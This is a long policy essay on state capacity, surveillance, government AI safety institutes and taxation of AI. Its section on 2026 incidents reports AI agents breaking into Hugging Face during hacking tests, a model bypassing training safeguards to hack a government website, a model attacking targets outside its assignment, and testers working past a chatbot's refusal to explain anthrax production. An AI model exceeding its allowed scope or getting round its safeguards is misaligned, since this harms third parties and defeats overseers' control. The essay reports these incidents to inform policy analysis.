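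Such a government might also fail to do its job. Tabarrok thinks the politics behind farm subsidies would be worse in a world state, because each citizen would bear an even smaller share of the cost of a favour to some group, and each vote would count for less.

One commenter objected that Tabarrok presents Bostrom as advocating measures that Bostrom only analyses. Tabarrok admitted to some loose wording but quoted Bostrom's summary for policymakers, which says that a general ability to deal with inventions that let anyone cause mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The commenter is right that this claim is conditional and that Bostrom does not endorse such measures overall, but Tabarrok is right that Bostrom offers no other general solution.

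A longer comment objected that inventing an antidote is not the same as putting it to use, and that a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time against an attacker who may need to succeed only once, in one place. Tabarrok replied that by an antidote he means something powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger if both appear together. This answers the objection by definition, but leaves open how many real inventions would qualify. The same commenter suggested that people might need unusually strong surveillance only for a limited period of high risk. Tabarrok replied that this works only if they have a reliable way to take the surveillance powers back afterwards.

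Both men would accept some moderate measures. Tabarrok thinks international monitoring has restrained nuclear weapons and could restrain a few other outstanding risks. He would rather governments fund beneficial technologies than ban dangerous ones, because a mistake in funding does less harm than a mistaken ban.

### What the Chinese police bought

Governments are also among the surveillance industry's best customers. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studies what happened when Chinese police forces bought facial-recognition systems. It combines news-based records of local unrest with government contracts and firms' software registrations. The study counted 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and examined nearly three million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

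Police forces bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more police spending, so the economists also looked at unrest predicted by the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious effect on police purchases. They found a similar result.

Police buy facial recognition systems where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without them wouldn't show whether they work. The study instead looked at weather that usually encourages protest. Such weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI, but AI bought by other government agencies made no such difference. Police forces with more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. A government that needs fewer officers depends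 less on their willingness to obey.

The purchases also changed the suppliers. Beraja and colleagues followed firms from their first police contract in an area that had seen above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The economists found no sign that firms without contracts suffered, so police demand probably increased total invention.

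These figures count new products, most of them small improvements, and the political motive is an inference from the timing of the contracts. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. Still, their results are some of the clearest evidence that a government can steer technology by buying it, in this case towards repression. Police contracts from quieter areas also led to more commercial software, so the effect doesn't seem to require a political motive. A health ministry might do something similar for disease monitoring, although the Chinese firms may have benefited partly from access to government data, which they could reuse in other products.

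The exports may also help other governments repress their citizens. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest.

### Keeping a capable state under control

Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson offer the best-known account of how people can have a strong state without tyranny. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that liberty depends on a balance between the power of the state and the power of society, meaning citizens' ability to organise, complain, vote and resist. If society is too weak, the state becomes despotic, as in China. People may live under feuds or oppressive customs if the state is too weak. The corridor is the space between these extremes, where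 the state and society both keep growing stronger, each forcing the other to improve.

Acemoglu and Robinson's formal model in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2023) explains why the balance between state and society can tip. Each invests in its own power. When they are nearly equal, a little more effort can decide which prevails, so both invest heavily. When one is far ahead, the other has little reason to invest, and the gap becomes permanent. On this account, the size of a new safety agency matters less than whether journalists, judges and voters gain the means to supervise it at about the same time. Acemoglu and Robinson use Sweden to answer the fear that a growing state leads to serfdom. From the 1930s its government took on large new responsibilities, but trade unions, farmers and voters were strong enough to control it.

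Caplan's objection to theories of state capacity applies here too, because the only evidence that a society is strong may be that it is free. The corridor is also easier to identify in hindsight than in advance.

Courts, elected politicians and the press can be safeguards against state power, but ending the American government's bulk collection of telephone records took almost fourteen years and an illegal leak. The National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' calls in bulk after the attacks of September 2001. From 2006 a special court approved this in secret, after hearing only the government's side. The public learned of the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave documents to journalists. An independent oversight board then reported that it could find no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In 2015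 an appeals court ruled that the law didn't authorise the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection soon afterwards.

The ability to leave is another safeguard. In the Cato Institute's *The Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that people now escape bad governments by "voting with their feet", which nobody could do under a world government. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's proposal in particular, because if surveillance has to cover every country to work, it leaves people nowhere to escape to. A national government can inspect its own laboratories without removing the option to leave.

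### Powers that outlast the governments that build them

Besley and Persson's model shows how a change of government can turn state capacity to a different use. Suppose that a unit of public goods is worth 1.5, and that rulers pay for public goods only if this value is above a threshold. For rulers who care equally about their own group and the group out of power, the threshold is 1, so they pay for public goods. If their successors give the other group a weight of only 0.1, the threshold rises to 1.8, and the money goes to the new rulers' supporters. The second government can raise as much as the first because the tax collectors and their records remain in place.

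Later rulers have sometimes misused records that a government collected for good reasons. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept an unusually complete population register for ordinary administrative purposes, and it included people's religion. The German occupiers used it to find Jews. About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians give several reasons for the difference, including the type of occupation, but the register clearly helped the killers.

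A democracy can also remove its own safeguards. American law kept census answers confidential until 1942, when Congress suspended that protection for the duration of the war. The Census Bureau provided detailed local counts that helped the army remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes on the West Coast, and in 1943 it gave the Secret Service the names of Japanese Americans around Washington. The courts offered little protection, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the army's exclusion order. Congress restored census confidentiality in 1947.

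People have dismantled surveillance systems as well. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, one for every 180 residents, and many more informers. Yet the regime collapsed within months, after Hungary opened its border with Austria and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it for West Germany. Protesters occupied the Stasi's offices, and people later gained the right to read their own files. The case supports Tabarrok's critics because it shows that a very intrusive system can end. It also supports Caplan and Somin because a freer country next door contributed greatly to the collapse.

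How dangerous a state capacity would be under a bad government depends on what else it can be used for. A tyrant would gain little from a vaccine factory. A wastewater network can detect a new virus in a city without identifying anyone who carries it, and an inspectorate with a few hundred biologists can't watch the whole population. The neck cameras in Bostrom's example, however, would be close to ideal for a tyrant. A tax office falls in between. Its records of what most people earn and who employs them would help a later government find and punish its opponents, and its revenue would pay the police.

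## Have governments used money and expertise to make AI safer?

The main public bodies that work on AI safety, in Britain, the United States and the European Union, employ a few hundred people in total to study companies' products. They are much closer to a small inspectorate than to a system of mass surveillance. Their job is difficult because private companies build nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 1944, an American president could have delayed the atomic bomb by giving an order to his own army, but to delay an AI model, a president would have to influence companies that the government doesn't run and that know much more about the model than its officials do.

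A government can pay for safety research, test companies' models, write rules for the companies, or build AI itself.

Research on safety can also make AI more capable. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better, hoping it would help AI follow human intentions. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT more useful, and ChatGPT's success drew a lot of money into building larger models. A public funder can't rule this out, but it can favour work with little commercial value, such as tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

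Testing makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the results, for example by fixing a fault or delaying a release. A good result may reassure customers and speed up adoption, which is harmful if the testers missed something.

Rules can redirect AI companies' own spending toward safety, and these companies have far more money than any safety agency. A government that builds AI itself adds to AI capabilities, so it improves safety only if it is more careful than the companies it replaces or uses its models mainly for protection.

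### Testers in London, Washington and Brussels

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts there trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm.

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. Hiring such people adds little to total safety research, because they were already doing protective work. The public gains mainly because these experts now advise ministers instead of their former employers.

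The American equivalent is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created the body to test models that companies submitted voluntarily. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, then renamed it again in autumn 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

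The American centre gets $10 million a year, about one eighth of the British institute's budget of roughly $80 million, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press story in La Nación. NIST's budget office puts the American budget at $11 million, and IFP, an American think tank, puts it at $15 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to make the centre permanent by law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A House committee advanced his bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

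The administration has also asked to raise the centre's budget to $28 million in 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Part of the increase would pay for testing models for cyber, chemical and biological threats. But the request also lists faster innovation, wider foreign use of American AI, and "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", so counting the whole $28 million as safety spending would be an overstatement. The same request would cut NIST's total funding by about 28%, excluding projects that members of Congress had added to the previous budget.

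Unlike the other two, the European Union's AI Office has legal power over developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine general-purpose models and require companies to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

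Forkast, a trade publication, puts the EU AI Office's staff at about 165 after a round of hiring. They have many duties besides supervising frontier models, including promoting European AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that considered the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

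### Seven minutes of investment

These budgets are tiny beside the money going into AI capability.

| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| CAISSI, yearly budget | about $10 million |
| AISI, yearly budget before an increase in October 2026 | about $80 million |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI companies in 2025, maximum value | $800 million |
| The Genesis Mission, an American AI-for-science programme, commitments by public agencies | over $5 billion |
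| Investment planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | about $725 billion |

The $725 billion figure comes from Tom's Hardware, which cites a Financial Times count made after the companies' first-quarter results. It is now too low, because Amazon and Alphabet both raised their investment plans in July. Even at $725 billion, the four companies invest the equivalent of CAISI's yearly budget about every seven minutes, and AISI's about every hour.

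The comparison exaggerates the problem. Most of the $725 billion pays for chips and data centres, many of which serve ordinary cloud customers, and a tester doesn't need to own a data centre to find a fault. Food inspection likewise costs much less than farming. Comparing government and company spending on AI safety would be more useful, but companies don't publish their figures in a consistent form.

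Still, the gap affects how a government could change the balance. Suppose private companies spend $725 billion on capability and $1 billion on safety (the second figure is invented). If the American government adds $5 billion of capability and $10 million of safety, the ratio falls from 725 to 1 to about 723 to 1. That improves the balance by the earlier test for public research, but only negligibly. A rule that moved 0.1% of the companies' planned investment into safety would shift $725 million, more than seventy times CAISI's budget. A small agency can therefore have a large effect, but only if its findings change what companies do.

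Public grants for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, are also small. AISI leads the Alignment Project, which had more than £15 million when it began in July 2025. The project's backers include the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A larger British programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 with £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It funds research into ways of proving mathematically that an AI system will stay within safe limits.

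The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research using AI. About 15 agencies have joined, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, largely in computing power and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The programme's director, Darío Gil, says a lack of money limits it. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Some of the research will be protective, since AI that helps design batteries can also help design vaccines. But Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, so the programme may partly replace other science.

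The 2027 budget request would also weaken some of the American government's defences. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the request would cut $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had already lost nearly 1,000 staff since January 2025. The cut is about forty times the proposed increase for CAISI. According to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026), the request would also reduce tax enforcement, which would make it harder for the state to raise money at existing tax rates. Congress often changes such requests substantially.

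Britain's budget of October 2026 leaned more towards protection. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for AISI, £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £60 million for a "Cyber Shield". These total £415 million, about two thirds of the £621 million in itemised AI spending reported in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The government also gave an extra £140 million to its Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies.

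That share covers only one round of new money. In 2025 the government had already promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Most of the security money also goes to defences against people who misuse AI, and relatively little goes to making the models themselves safer. In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, Britain is buying more defensive technology than safety technology. This is reasonable for a country that builds few frontier models, because it can deploy a defence without a foreign company's cooperation.

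OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models in Britain's biosecurity work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is more than the government's £165 million, although credits cost the companies less than their listed price. This gives researchers good tools cheaply, but it could make ministers more reluctant to anger companies whose models AISI tests.

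### Preparing to regulate

How much should a government spend before it knows what rules it wants? The legal scholars Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that it should spend generously on the ability to regulate AI and postpone most of the restrictions. They make five assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, which could change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may well arrive within about ten years.
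2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially if governments manage it sensibly.
3. Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
4. It will eventually need some governance, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
5. Competent institutions take a long time to build.

The fifth assumption is the reason to start early. Suppose an agency needs four years to hire experts, learn to test models and write workable rules, and that convincing evidence of a danger appears two years before the danger itself. If the government waits for that evidence before starting, the agency will be ready two years after the danger arrives.

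Winter and Bullock want developers to report on their most advanced models, and they want protection for employees who warn the government about risks. They would let officials test models before release, share information with allies and update legal definitions without a new statute. They also propose voluntary standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them would have the model.

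They reject leaving everything to the market, because competition encourages companies to hurry and the worst harms would fall on other people. But they think restrictions written today could target the wrong thing, delay useful inventions and push developers into countries with less oversight. They argue that preparing to regulate avoids most of these problems and that taxpayers bear the rest.

Shulman and Thornley valued a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe this decade at $646 billion. If CAISSI received the $100 million a year that Obernolte suggests, it would cost $1 billion over ten years. Using Shulman and Thornley's valuation, it would justify that cost if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by only roughly 1.5 in a million.

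Winter and Bullock go further and say that almost anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly would be worth the cost. This is too strong, since spending nothing was best in a third of Jones's simulations. The measures they list also aren't all negligible burdens for companies, because mandatory testing before release could become a serious one if the testers were slow.

Winter and Bullock would let development continue and rely on officials to recognise when to intervene. Their case is weakest where harm could arrive before the evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman start from similar uncertainty but recommend slow adoption. Winter and Bullock's approach is preferable if one expects clear warnings, but anyone who expects a sudden disaster should favour restrictions now.

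The next government may also waste what this one prepares, and Tabarrok's doubts about politicians' incentives apply as much to a new agency as to an old one.

### The fear of falling behind

Many politicians and companies oppose even modest restrictions because rival countries may not adopt them. Vice President J.D. Vance warned at a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That year, OpenAI told American officials that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. If the country that leads in AI will shape how the world uses it, a safety rule that slows down a careful country could make the world less safe by giving that influence to a careless rival.

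Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes both statements and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief they support, that countries must give up safety oversight to win the race. He doesn't dispute that countries are competing, but argues that giving up oversight makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

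He finds that leads don't last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. More recent tests point the same way. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the delay had been six to ten months. (This compares open models with closed ones, so it is only an indirect measure of the gap between countries, but both of the open models it names, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese.)

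Abiri argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, where a firm can often meet a stricter standard with a better product. That research shows that regulation doesn't always hold an industry back, but it isn't strong evidence about rules for frontier AI.

He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and to help more groups make biological weapons later. In the long term, he thinks rival countries would deploy AI that is at least as capable as humans and that nobody could control.

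His argument about short leads has two weaknesses. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could become permanent, so short leads might be worth more than they were in the past. And if capabilities spread within months, one country's rules can't keep them from dangerous people for long. His evidence therefore supports the claim that racing brings little benefit better than it supports the claim that one country's regulation brings a lot.

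How much of its lead a country loses to a rule depends on how long the rule delays a model. A country that is six months ahead and requires six weeks of testing before release would still be four and a half months ahead, even if developers did nothing else during the tests. An open-ended ban would use up the whole lead.

A government that fears a rival can also slow that rival down. The United States has long restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by the head of Nvidia, it agreed to let the chipmaker sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. Congress is now considering tighter controls. A government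 that gave up safety rules to stay ahead, and then sold its rival the means to catch up, would lose much of the benefit of both policies.

### Should the state build AI itself?

In his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner went well beyond testing and rules. As Winter and Bullock describe his proposal, the American government would eventually forbid private companies to work on transformative AI and would build it in an "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.)

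A government project would have advantages for safety. If it replaced all the American companies, none of them could release a model early to beat the others. Its managers could spend six months on a safety problem without losing customers. Soldiers and intelligence officers could guard the model weights better than most companies can. Voters would also have some indirect control over decisions that a few executives now make.

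But a national project ends competition only within one country. A foreign government would probably see it as a weapons programme and start or enlarge its own, as the Soviet Union did after the atomic bomb. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of competition between states suggests that neither government could be relied on to slow down if the rivalry were hostile.

Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to find. Today a worried researcher can resign and speak publicly, join a competitor or take evidence to a regulator. In a classified national project, speaking publicly could be a crime, there would be no competitor to join, and the government would inspect its own work. The government would also own a technology that could make soldiers, police and tax collectors less necessary, which is close to what worries Caplan about future tyrannies.

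A single government AI project would need a larger state than any other proposal for AI safety. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest $725 billion in 2026, about 24 times what the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money. Matching that through taxation would raise American taxes from 25.6% of GDP to roughly 28%. But a single project would need less than four competing companies buy, and it could take over existing data centres, though it would have to compensate their owners.

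A less drastic option is a public developer that works alongside the companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that adding a cautious public developer to the race can reduce risk in some settings. A public developer could build models for testing and defence, train independent experts and publish safety methods. But it could speed up the race if the companies hurried to stay ahead of it. Despite comparisons with the Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission is neither kind of project, because it relies on AI companies' models and does not restrict what they build.

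### Access without authority

Several incidents in 2026 tested what governments knew about frontier AI. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself.) Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

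The victim noticed the break-in, and the developer traced it. A larger testing institute would not necessarily have done better, because the attack happened inside a company's own evaluation, before outside testers would normally be involved. Officials need a law requiring companies to report such cases quickly, which costs very little public money.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The reporting duty is narrow. Most of the incidents the law defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a developer may not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers incidents at large developers, takes effect in January 2027.

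In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Britain's October budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go wrong. In the United States, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force had told AI companies to disclose incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

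AISI's record shows that expertise can help a government find risks without giving it control over them. Very few governments could have run the tests that the institute ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the company began releasing it in early September. According to The Next Web, the testers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests about hacking and gave the model tasks in a simulated network. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment. (Such an attack tampers with software that the target later installs.) An earlier OpenAI model had done so in 6.3% of runs.

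Anthropic, however, reportedly didn't give the institute its latest model. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cites the Financial Times for this and quotes the British government's reply that AISI continues to work closely with Anthropic. The reply also called AISI the world's best-funded institute of its kind. Britain's funding had paid for skilled testers but hadn't given them a right to see the model. Parliament could create that right without raising taxes, though a developer might then release its models later in Britain than elsewhere.

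The European Union has that right but fewer experts to use it. Forkast reports that on 29 August the AI Office asked more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for information about safety and copyright, and issued no fines in the first month. A slow start is normal for a new regulator. The AI Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear whether the Act covers an accident in a company's own tests. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

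### An agency loses its voice

CAISI lacked money and authority, and during 2026 it lost some of its independence. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as well. In June Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test results (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre still wasn't publishing its research and White House officials had asked its staff to report to them informally. The centre is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*).

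Both changes have possible justifications. A published test can show attackers which model to use, and an agency closer to the president may get more attention and money. But when the results are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the centre found nothing, found a danger that a company then fixed, or found one that politicians preferred to ignore. The American road safety agency, by comparison, publishes its crash-test results, so buyers can avoid unsafe cars.

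The centre still produces useful work through partners. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test it had developed with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. Even when a model identified a question as potentially harmful, it usually answered anyway.

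Washington's main response to the summer's incidents relied on companies to police themselves. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed that each company would hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, each should also have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

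Dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and auditors can't penalize a company that breaks the accord. When the Associated Press reported on the accord in November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. CAISSI would have been an obvious choice to monitor them.

### From a letter to a law

Expert advice had a more visible effect in Britain. On 30 November, AISI published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s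 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the same day. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a G20 agreement in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the intended principles, which include human control of AI, openness about incidents and independent checks on developers. AISI is to propose international standards. The institute had thus persuaded a head of government to make its concerns a priority, which a purely private laboratory would have found harder.

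None of this has yet required a company to change a model. Britain's testing remains voluntary, and a G20 agreement may have no legal force. The planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of essential services and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it focuses more on the organisations attacked than on the companies whose AI carries out the attacks. The government's own defences are also weak in places. In the week before Burnham spoke, a cyberattack forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it.

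In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is redrafting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. It would leave stricter state laws in force. More than two dozen House members have also formed a group that plans to investigate AI failures with help from contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. The bill will need Republican votes, because Democrats hold only 56 of the 60 Senate votes most bills need to get past a filibuster.

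## How would taxing AI affect safety and the public's hold on government?

A tax on AI would need fewer Senate votes than the FRONTIER Act. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Congress can pass major tax and spending bills by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Congress couldn't use this procedure for rules about audits or incident reports, which aren't mainly about money, and the president could still veto a tax bill. But when most legislation is stalled, a tax is one of the more plausible AI laws.

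Faivre and Cen give three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harmful activity, to compensate the people it harms, and to pay for oversight. Many supporters of AI taxes also worry that AI will shrink the revenue governments already have.

### What governments collect from work

In 2023 personal income tax supplied 23.7% of tax revenue in the average OECD country and social security contributions 25.5%, according to the OECD. Together they supplied 49.2%, compared with 63.5% in the United States. Not all of this is a tax on work, because people also pay income tax on pensions, dividends and rent. The OECD (2025) divided income tax by source for 29 countries and found that wages supplied between 60% and 80% of it in 15 of them. If wages supplied 70% of income tax in the average country, taxes on work, including social security contributions, would make up about 42% of all tax revenue there.

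AI has not visibly reduced this revenue so far. The OECD reports that in 2024 income tax rose as a share of GDP in 28 of the 36 countries with data, and social security contributions rose in 26, partly because governments raised effective tax rates on labour.

The worry is about machines that could do nearly all paid work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can collect from wages falls towards zero as owners of capital receive more of the economy's income. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI output, gives their result as

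maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how much taxed work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and α rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the maximum falls from 46% of GDP to 18%. (Governments would have to tax wages at more than 75% to reach these limits, so they would really collect much less.)

A government could collect a smaller share of the economy and still have more money. If AI also tripled the size of the economy, 18% of the new total would be more than 46% of the old one. Shulman and Thornley's package, at $40 billion a year, could therefore remain affordable long after taxes on wages had stopped covering pensions. But millions of voters who had lost their jobs would also want that money.

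### Taxes on computing and on output

Korinek and Lockwood expect taxation to change in two stages. In the first, people earn less but still consume most of what the economy produces, so governments should rely on consumption taxes. These could include a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for a model's output. Consumers would pay the tax, but businesses would be exempt. Korinek and Lockwood are less keen on taxing compute, the chips and data centres that AI runs on, because this would discourage productive investment.

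They say they consider taxes only as a source of revenue and leave out existential risk. Someone who wanted to delay dangerous AI could reasonably reverse both recommendations. A compute tax discourages investment, including in the largest training runs. A token tax on consumers raises the price of homework help but costs nothing to a company that uses thousands of copies of its own model to design the next one.

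Faivre and Cen draw a similar distinction. They argue that a tax on use makes sense where harm grows with use, but that the tax should fall on developers for harms that are hard to reverse, such as the release of a frontier model without safeguards.

A compute tax could also steer research in an unwelcome direction. Higher energy prices led inventors to patent energy-saving technology, and higher computing prices would probably lead developers to look for ways to train models with less computing. Faivre and Cen count more efficient training among the benefits of taxing data centres' electricity. It would help people who live near data centres, whose bills rise as the centres strain the grid. (Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' use of electricity.) But a method that lets a large company train a model on fewer chips may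 also let a small group train a dangerous one, and inspectors who find AI projects by looking for large data centres would then miss more projects.

Safety work also uses computing. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on every kind of training could discourage companies from adapting a model to their own purposes. By the same reasoning, it could discourage them from training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The government could exempt safety work, but officials would then have to decide what qualifies.

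Other economists tie the case for an AI tax to the labour market. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that a government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual ones. That moment has no fixed relation to how dangerous AI is. A model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon years before it leads accountants to consider manual work.

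In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems own most capital and use much of what they produce for their own purposes, so taxes on human consumption no longer reach it. The government then has to tax AI capital directly. They compare this capital to a growing tree that people can harvest now or leave to grow. In their simplest version the best annual tax rate is

τ = 1 − β,

where β is the value people place on consumption a year from now relative to consumption today. At a β of 0.96, the tax is 4%. If AI capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, it still grows by about 15%. More patient people should choose a lower tax, because they gain more from letting the capital grow.

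The possibility of disaster could reverse that advice. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people who care more about the future have a stronger reason to give up consumption for safety. The harvesting model leaves out the risk of disaster, so a finance ministry that followed it would treat fast growth in AI capital only as a source of future revenue.

### A tax on risk and a reward for safety

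A "risk tax" would be a Pigovian tax on danger, equal to the expected harm to other people. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model adds a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe of the size Shulman and Thornley consider. At their value of $7 million per life, and counting only American deaths, the tax should be about $1.3 billion. If the true probability were ten times higher, the tax should be $13 billion, and if it were ten times lower, $130 million. Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies impose on others, but they call estimates of its probability and harm inherently speculative.

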